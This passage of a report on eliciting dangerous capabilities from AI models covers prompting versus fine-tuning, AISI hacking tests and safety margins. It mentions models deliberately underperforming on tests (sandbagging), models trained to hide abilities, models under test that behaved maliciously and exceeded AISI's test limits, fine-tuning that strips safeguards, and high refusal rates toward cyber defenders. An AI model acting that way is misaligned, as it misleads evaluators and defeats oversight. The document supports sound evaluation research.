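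Wallace and colleagues also asked how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned version scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. They did not fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution for a release decision.

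If evaluators only compare each new open-weight model with existing ones, and each is slightly more capable than the last, every release can look acceptable while the series reaches a dangerous level. Evaluators therefore also need an absolute threshold, and whether a model crosses it may depend on how hard someone tried to elicit its best performance.

### Gains from compliance and gains in skill

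The gpt-oss results show how easily a single before-and-after comparison can mix two effects. A helpful-only version makes it possible to separate them:

$$S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{released}} = (S_{\text{helpful}} - S_{\text{released}}) + (S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{helpful}})$$

The first bracket is the gain from removing refusals, and the second is the gain from training on the task, including any improvement in tool use.

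Suppose that a released model scores 0 because it refuses everything, its helpful-only version scores 30, and further training on the task raises that to 36. A jailbreak that only gets the released model to comply also scores 30. The jailbreak's recovered share is 30/36, or 83%, when measured from the released model, but zero when measured from the helpful-only version, because it recovered none of the six points that came from better skill. The 83% figure is useful for judging whether the public model's safeguards hold, but it greatly overstates how well prompts can replace training at drawing out skill. The helpful-only version is the right baseline for that question.

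This problem does not affect every test. Wallace and colleagues saw many refusals on only one of their four internal biology tests, because the other three cover ordinary laboratory work. They compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only o3 in biology, but with the ordinary o3 in cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. A low refusal rate does not guarantee full effort, though, since a model can give a vague or useless answer instead of refusing.

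### Five ways to spend eight GPU-hours

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared prompts, scaffolds and training under one fixed budget of eight hours on an H100 (a data-centre GPU), which cost less than $36. They tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 36 challenges from a competition for secondary-school students. With a single try at each challenge and up to 20 rounds of interaction, it solved 58%. They allowed no human hints and no help from a stronger model, so every improvement had to come from the agent's own attempts.

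| Method | What changes | What the budget allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Nothing | Up to 33 tries at each challenge |
| Longer attempts | The limit on rounds | 5 tries of 50 rounds each |
| Prompt refinement | The prompt for each challenge | Up to 15 tries, each with a revised prompt |
| Workflow refinement | The scaffold | A redesigned scaffold and up to 3 extra tries |
| Self-training | The weights | Training on 33 successful attempts and up to 3 extra tries |

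Prompt refinement improved results the most. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and added a note to the prompt listing one thing to stop doing and up to three to try next. The best result within the budget was more than 40% above the baseline, so the agent solved at least 81% of the challenges.

Some of that gain comes from having more than one try. Repeated sampling is a fairer comparison, and it solved fewer challenges despite getting more than twice as many tries for the same money. The notes therefore helped, and testers who report only repeated sampling will understate what a user could do with this simple trick.

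Wei and colleagues had the model write new advice for every challenge, whereas GEPA searches for one prompt that works on a whole set of questions. METR's rule of thumb counts a failure as real if each task needs its own hint, but that rule is meant for hints from someone who knows more than the model. Here the model wrote the hints itself, and the only outside information it received was that it had failed, which a hacker would usually know anyway.

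For self-training, the agent attempted 54 practice challenges once each, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on its 33 successes. After five passes through this data, the fine-tuned model did better than the original on the test challenges at every number of tries. After ten passes, its single-try score on the practice challenges was even higher, but its solutions had become more alike and it gained less from repeated tries. Yue and colleagues found a similar trade-off with RL.

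The budget put self-training at a disadvantage. Collecting the data, training and testing took 7.1 of the eight hours, whereas prompt refinement could use nearly the whole budget for testing. But because training happens only once, data collection and training would use less than a tenth of the total with ten times as many challenges and ten times the budget. Wei and colleagues also used a very simple form of training and suggest that reinforcement learning might do better. Their ranking is good evidence about an attacker with $36, but much weaker evidence about one with the million-dollar budget assumed in the gpt-oss study.

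They combined each method only with repeated sampling and did not refine the prompts of the self-trained model, so the study does not show how much the methods would gain together. Tiwari and colleagues got better results by optimizing the prompt after RL, so combining the methods would probably have beaten either one alone here too.

Prompt refinement also needs an environment that the attacker can reset. An attacker can retry freely against a program on their own computer, but not against a login page that locks the account after a few failures. An attacker with only one chance can't use repeated sampling or prompt refinement, and is left with longer attempts, better scaffolds and training in advance. Longer attempts stopped helping beyond 40 rounds, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. Training may therefore matter most in the live attacks that evaluators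 worry about, and a test that the agent can restart at will may make prompting look like a better substitute for training than it is.

The ranking is uncertain because there are only 36 challenges. The published error bars reflect variation between attempts at the same challenges, and a different set of challenges could move every score by several points.

Wei and colleagues found large gains from methods that used little compute, while the extra methods in the gpt-oss study added almost nothing in cybersecurity. The different starting points probably explain much of this. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive RL on tasks that require tools, and its testers used the highest reasoning setting. The Qwen agent was an older model in a standard scaffold, attempting easier challenges, so it had more obvious failures left to fix.

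### Current practice at the companies

Wei and colleagues also reviewed what earlier cybersecurity evaluations had tried. The British and American government institutes gave OpenAI's o1 up to 10 attempts and tested limits of up to 100 rounds. OpenAI counted the best of 12 attempts for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic the best of 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these groups refined prompts between attempts, redesigned the scaffold automatically or trained the model on its own successes. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and publish evidence that it has.

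By 2026, removing refusals before a test had become a visible part of company practice. In its July system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The ordinary version refused, while the helpful-only version tried but fell well short of the necessary capability. A tester with only the ordinary version could not have told whether the model was refusing a task it could do or was unable to do it. In September, Anthropic again used a helpful-only version for the influence-campaign test of Claude Mythos 5.1.

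Testing a helpful-only version rules out refusal as the reason for a low score, but that version may not have been trained on the task. A tester could still underestimate it, just as a tester would miss the last six points of the 30-point model in the example above. The influence-campaign result could be an underestimate for this reason, though "well below" suggests that a small gain from training would not have changed the conclusion.

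Safeguards can also sit outside the model's weights. Many companies run classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Switching off a classifier does not change the model, so a model trained to refuse may still do so. Anthropic released its June 2026 model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 has the relevant ones lifted. Testing only Fable 5 in those areas would mostly measure the safeguards rather than the model's capabilities.

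OpenAI similarly gives some professionals different access from the public. Network defenders had been running into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. What users can get a model to do through prompts now depends partly on who they are.

OpenAI's ratings also take tools into account. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra in its system card as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. To be rated Critical, a model must be able either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can do this "with the right tools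 and access". The rating therefore applies to the model together with a good scaffold, and a tester with a poor scaffold could have missed the capability.

Training a model separately for each danger is much more work than removing its refusals. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. A full worst-case test would need suitable training data for each risk. Even in the gpt-oss study, researchers trained the model for only two of the three risks that OpenAI tracked. They left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from the threshold and had already been trained on many software and research tasks, so they expected little from more fine-tuning.

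### Testing by the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in a statement quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop that internet access and disabled classifiers are standard in its cybersecurity testing. These generous conditions make a low score more informative, but they also carry risks. The statement concerned an incident in which models under test behaved maliciously, and more severely than AISI had expected. OpenAI admitted the same day that its own models had gone outside the limits set for tests by AISI and by Irregular, a private testing firm.

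According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, AISI accepts that its comparison of open-weight and closed models may have slightly underestimated the open ones because it did not tune them for the tests. This omission matters more for open models, since anyone can fine-tune them. The underestimate may be slight on average, but fine-tuning can make a much larger difference, as it did for Oak in the auditing game. Oak was an extreme case, though, because it was deliberately trained to hide the ability.

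Attackers can also afford more attempts with a cheaper model. A long run in one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 runs with DeepSeek cost as much as one with Claude.

### Two models in a hardened network

AISI places models in simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to measure whether they can carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small company network with weak defences. AISI reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI then built harder ranges.

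The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave any route open. In December, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had broken into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation. If the runs were independent, the true success rate under these conditions is very likely above 78%.

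The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its success rate from the intended starting point, or against active defenders, could be considerably lower. The result also does not show what a member of the public could do with the safeguards on.

The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists disabled safeguards as a condition of the test and mentions no further training. This is consistent with access and a scaffold being enough to reveal the capability without training the models for the task, but abstracts leave out a lot, so the omission doesn't confirm it. OpenAI may also have trained both models on similar work before AISI received them. At most, then, the test shows prompts and tools bringing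 out a capability that earlier RL had produced, not prompts replacing RL.

The test separates skill from compliance. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, worked in the same range with its safeguards off and never succeeded, so switching off the safeguards cannot by itself explain the Astra models' success. They must have been better at the task, or at least better suited to the way AISI ran it.

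Sol does have some hacking skill, despite its zero. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges against real software and hardware, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra managed 63%, 30% and 39%, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. A model with Sol's scores has many of the separate skills that an attack requires but seldom gets through a long chain of steps. RL could help by making each step more reliable, so AISI's result doesn't show whether a trained version of Sol would have broken in.

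## What a prompting-only evaluation can support

A company that has searched over prompts and found only low scores usually wants to conclude that its model is safe to release. The argument has three premises:

1. The search found no score above the danger threshold.
2. The people of concern can change only the model's inputs.
3. Their search will be no better than the evaluator's.

If all three are true, those people cannot push the model past the threshold on this test. To make a claim about real harm, the evaluator must also argue that a model that fails the test would fail at causing that harm. Redwood Research, in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, calls such a test a proxy task because it stands in for the harm.

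The search itself supports only the first premise. That is why *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, instead defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Redwood's bound covers particular models in a particular setting and depends on assumptions that the evaluator must defend separately, such as who will use the model and how skilled they are.

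### Which models the argument fits

The argument works best for a closed model, which runs on the company's servers and which users can reach only by sending it inputs. It assumes that nobody will search for prompts better than the evaluator did, which is doubtful. Redwood Research treats this as a comparison of labour and skill. A test team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists it imitates, and its members are probably more skilled. No team can match everyone who experiments with AI models, but lone attackers mostly depend on methods that other people publish, and the testers can read those too. The company can also repeat the test as methods improve, and restrict the model if the result gets worse.

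A good prompting-only evaluation can support a limited, temporary claim that lone attackers using current methods are unlikely to get a closed model past the threshold. The claim is much weaker for a government with its own research team. It also depends on the evaluator having tested a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with a good scaffold and as many attempts as an attacker could make.

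Some companies also sell a fine-tuning service that trains a private copy of a closed model on examples the customer uploads, so customers can change the model as well as its inputs. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples got past GPT-3.5's safeguards. A company can screen uploads and limit training, but its evaluators should then try to bring out the dangerous capability through the same service, under the same limits. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights can require a new assessment even if the model has not changed.

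If the weights are public or stolen, attackers can train the model, combine training with prompts, and keep improving their methods for years, and the company can't take the model back. A low score from prompting alone doesn't measure what attackers could achieve through training, which is one of their main options. Even so, according to Che and colleagues, Meta's safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before their release reportedly did not include attacks that altered the model. Because weights can be stolen, a safety claim about a closed model that is based on prompting also depends on the company's security.

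The argument also works poorly for a model that its developer will train further. Even a developer with no wish to cause harm could take the model past the threshold with another round of RL, and the old score applies only to the old weights. A safety claim should therefore expire when the weights change substantially. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company replaced in February 2026, had a similar rule. It called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or after six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

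### A threshold of 60

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test. It starts at 35, and the best prompt anyone finds raises it to 45. The company appears to have 15 points to spare. Rearranging the definition of the recovered share $R$ gives the score that weight training would reach:

$$S_{\text{weights}} = S_{\text{start}} + \frac{S_{\text{prompt}} - S_{\text{start}}}{R} = 35 + \frac{10}{R}$$

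| Recovered share | Implied score after weight training |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 85 |
| 0.05 | 235 |

The model stays below the threshold only if the share is above 0.4. Experiments with ordinary models have found shares both above and below 0.4, so the 15 points offer little reassurance when someone can train the model.

The last row is impossible on a test with a maximum of 100, because a search that has gained 10 points on such a test cannot have a share as low as 0.05. That share did occur in the unlearning experiments, where prompts added 2 points and tampering added 40. The formula only restates the definition of $R$, so it gives a sensible estimate only if the chosen $R$ suits the task.

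Dividing by $R$ also magnifies errors. If luck moved the prompted score by up to five points in either direction, the true gain from prompting is between 5 and 15 points. With $R = 0.5$, the implied score is between 45 and 65, a range that includes the threshold.

The share also has to be measured with the same kind of search that produced the prompted score. Suppose a better optimizer raises the prompted score from 45 to 50. If the evaluator keeps using a share of 0.5, the implied score rises from 55 to 65, although the model and the training have not changed. The better search has a higher share, so the evaluator would need to measure that share again.

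### Why a share does not carry over to another task

The share of the training gain that prompting recovers depends on why the model was failing. If the model misreads the required answer format, a single line of instructions fixes the problem, and the share is close to 1. On another task, the model may make small mistakes throughout a long piece of work. Instructions do little to prevent these, but RL can reduce them. Suppose prompting raises the score on this second task from 35 to 45, and the share is really 0.2. An evaluator who applies the first task's share of 1 will expect a trained score of 45 from a model that could reach 85.

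In the soft-prompt experiments described earlier, the same method on the same model recovered much less on university-level mathematics than on school problems, so the share recovered can vary widely even within one subject. A model may also refuse or underperform only on dangerous tasks, and a share measured on harmless tasks would not reflect this.

Measuring the share on the dangerous task itself would solve the problem, but the evaluator would have to train the model on that task first. The evaluator could then use the trained model's score instead of an estimate.

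### Leaving a safety margin

Instead of estimating the share, an evaluator can assume a pessimistic value $R_{\min}$ and require the prompted score to stay low enough even then. For a danger threshold $T$, the condition is

$$S_{\text{prompt}} < S_{\text{start}} + R_{\min}\,(T - S_{\text{start}})$$

With $R_{\min} = 0.2$, the limit in the example is $35 + 0.2 \times 25 = 40$. The prompted score of 45 is over the limit, so the company would have to treat the model as possibly dangerous or investigate further.

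A careless search easily passes this rule. An evaluator who tries three bad prompts and gains nothing stays at 35, which is below 40. The margin makes sense only if the evaluator can also show that the search was good.

Nobody knows how large the margin should be, either. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer.

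According to estimates that AISI cites, common elicitation techniques can improve performance more than a sixfold increase in compute would, so better elicitation alone might have used up the buffer. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps.

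A company can also apply a safety margin without quantifying it. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This is cautious, but outsiders cannot check how much doubt the company needs before doing so.

### Testing the search on planted abilities

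An evaluator can show that a search is good by running it on models with a known hidden ability. Redwood Research builds on the password-locked models described earlier to set out a procedure:

1. Build one set of tasks to represent the evaluation and another to represent real use.
2. Train a model to do badly on the first set and well on the second.
3. Run the elicitation method on the evaluation tasks.
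4. Check whether the result predicts how well the model does in simulated use.
5. Repeat with other tasks and other ways of hiding the ability.

Suppose a search finds the planted ability in 20 models out of 20. At 95% confidence, the search's failure rate could still be as high as 14%, since a search that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row. This bound applies only to abilities hidden in similar ways.

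Testing a varied set of planted abilities would help with the worry that deliberately locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. Redwood Research raises another problem that seems harder to solve. Researchers can confirm only that a search recovers performance they have already seen, so the procedure can't test for abilities that nobody has yet brought out.

For a prompt search, the planted ability should also respond to natural requests, not just to an arbitrary password.

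### Fine-tuning as a deliberately harsher test

Che and colleagues propose testing language models by fine-tuning them, even if users will only be able to prompt them. This provides a safety margin, much as safety engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect. If the fine-tuned model in the example stays below 60, prompts alone will probably not get the original model to 60 either.

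In experiments with unlearned models, fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt search almost every time, and it needed less computation than the strongest prompt searches. Three common patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well eleven attacks worked across the models, so an attack's success is far from independent of the others'. This makes it more plausible that a few fine-tuning runs can indicate that prompts nobody has tried would succeed.

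The comparison with buildings is imperfect. A heavier load applies more of the same force, but training a model's weights is a different kind of change from prompting it and won't necessarily have a larger effect. In the original GEPA experiments, optimized prompts beat RL by 19 points on one benchmark. An evaluator who uses training as a harsher test should therefore also run a prompt search on both the original model and the trained one.

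The argument for training a model as part of the test goes back to "When can we trust model evaluations?" (2023), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger was concerned that a model might deliberately do badly when it recognises a test. A prompting-only evaluation gives the model no reason to do otherwise, so the evaluator has to assume that it is trying. Training on the task penalises bad answers, which should stop the model from doing badly on purpose. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from the same pool as the test questions does this more dependably than reinforcement learning, which can reinforce only what the model already tries. Hubinger recommended both methods only for finding out what a model can do, not what it would choose to do.

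Redwood Research accepts that a sufficiently capable model could also, in principle, influence its own training, but worries more about ordinary failures. Supervised fine-tuning usually teaches a model to copy people, and the human way of doing a task may not suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did. A model that learned to work like those people could do worse than it would have on its own. Expert examples are also expensive, and there may be too few of them to bring out the skill.

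*The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (Carlsmith, 2023) is more optimistic. It proposes that if a model is capable of a task and people can check the result, existing training methods can, with rare exceptions, get the model to do it. The hypothesis excludes wildly superhuman models. If it is right, then when a well-run training attempt fails on a checkable task, that is strong evidence that the model can't do the task. The password-locked models mostly fit the hypothesis, at least when the researchers had good examples. But many dangerous tasks are hard to check safely. For example, evaluators can't build a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work.

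### Reasons to rely on prompting

Fine-tuning can make a closed model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that training raises the score of the model in the example to 65, but 10 points of the gain come from skills that the training taught. If prompts can bring out at most the other 20 points, users of the closed model can never get past 55. A company relying on the score of 65 might delay a release unnecessarily or pay for safeguards it doesn't need. For an open-weight model, 65 is the right estimate, because attackers can fine-tune it too.

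Evaluators can reduce the risk of teaching the model an ability by training it on different tasks from those in the test, but the training may then miss an ability that the model hides only on the test tasks, as with Oak in the auditing game. Redwood Research warns that this can happen even with a random split if there are only ten tasks. Using training tasks similar to the test tasks makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, but also makes the training more likely to teach it one.

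Fine-tuning requires good demonstrations or a reliable way to score outputs, and detailed demonstrations of a dangerous task can themselves be dangerous. It also takes more expert time than a prompt search. Many outside testers have only black-box access, so in practice they can run a prompting-only evaluation or none at all.

RL doesn't give an upper bound on capability either. Suppose the model succeeds at a task once in a million attempts. If training on the failures doesn't change those odds, an RL run of 280,000 attempts, about as long as the one in the longer GEPA comparison described earlier, has only a 24% chance of producing at least one success. The other 76% of the time, the evaluator sees no successes on a task that the model can do.

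Some evidence can also make a low prompted score more believable without any training. Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, and their scores often improve fairly smoothly from one generation to the next. Redwood Research suggests checking whether a model's results break either pattern, which could mean the model is deliberately underperforming. This check works poorly for unfamiliar skills, because nobody knows what pattern to expect. If a company can show that deliberate underperformance is unlikely, Redwood considers it enough to prompt a version of the model that has been trained not to refuse.

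### Forecasting rare successes from many samples

The public will make far more attempts with a popular model than any evaluator can. Even 1,000 straight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of about 0.3%, or around 3,000 successes in a million attempts.

Evaluators with access to token probabilities can estimate the chance of a rare dangerous answer even if the model never produces it during testing. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the chance that the model will produce that answer to a given prompt. The evaluator calculates this for many prompts and tracks how the highest value grows as the number of prompts increases. In an invented example, the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts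 will produce the dangerous answer 1% of the time.

The pattern may not continue, and the forecast also assumes that the test prompts resemble those users will send. An attacker who optimizes prompts rather than drawing them at random may find a far worse one much sooner. The method also can't predict what happens after someone changes the weights. It therefore strengthens a safety claim mainly for closed models in ordinary use.

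### What companies and the European Union require

Several AI companies have published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists "full capability elicitation" as a shared feature of these policies. This means that the companies intend not to underestimate what their models can do, though they differ in how much they promise.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, tests should approximate what the expected attackers could get out of the model, using its highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. The effort depends on what attackers will be able to do, for example "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The wording therefore does not clearly require fine-tuning on the dangerous task if the weights will stay private. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower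 bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to reassess its evaluations as techniques improve.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026) explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It repeats the point about lower bounds, but also states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, which a lower bound alone cannot do. OpenAI adds expert testing, other evidence and "appropriate safety margins", but doesn't specify how large those margins should be. The details may have changed since then. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*.

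Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. Version 2.2 of its policy required the company to show that researchers with realistic resources "cannot elicit sufficiently useful results from the model". Anthropic told its testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and to consider gains from "scaffolding, finetuning, and expert prompting". At a minimum, testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often, but they did not have to train it on each dangerous task.

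The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It has no equivalent rule and mentions elicitation only in its record of earlier changes. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to publish a report every three to six months with its evaluations and reasoning. This gives the company more freedom to choose its methods, and makes it harder for outsiders to say in advance what would count as too little elicitation. Anthropic also describes how it assesses risk in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with Californian law.

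The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific than OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind aims to test models with suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that the tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with them.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, to minimise the risk of underestimating a model, and to match what relevant attackers could realistically do. The methods it mentions include fine-tuning and prompt engineering. An example framework by METR (2025), an earlier version of which followed a draft of the Code, also includes standards for evaluators' qualifications and resources. How much evaluators need to train a closed model under the Code probably depends on which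 attackers the company considers realistic. If those include people who might steal the weights, prompting alone would not match what such attackers could do.
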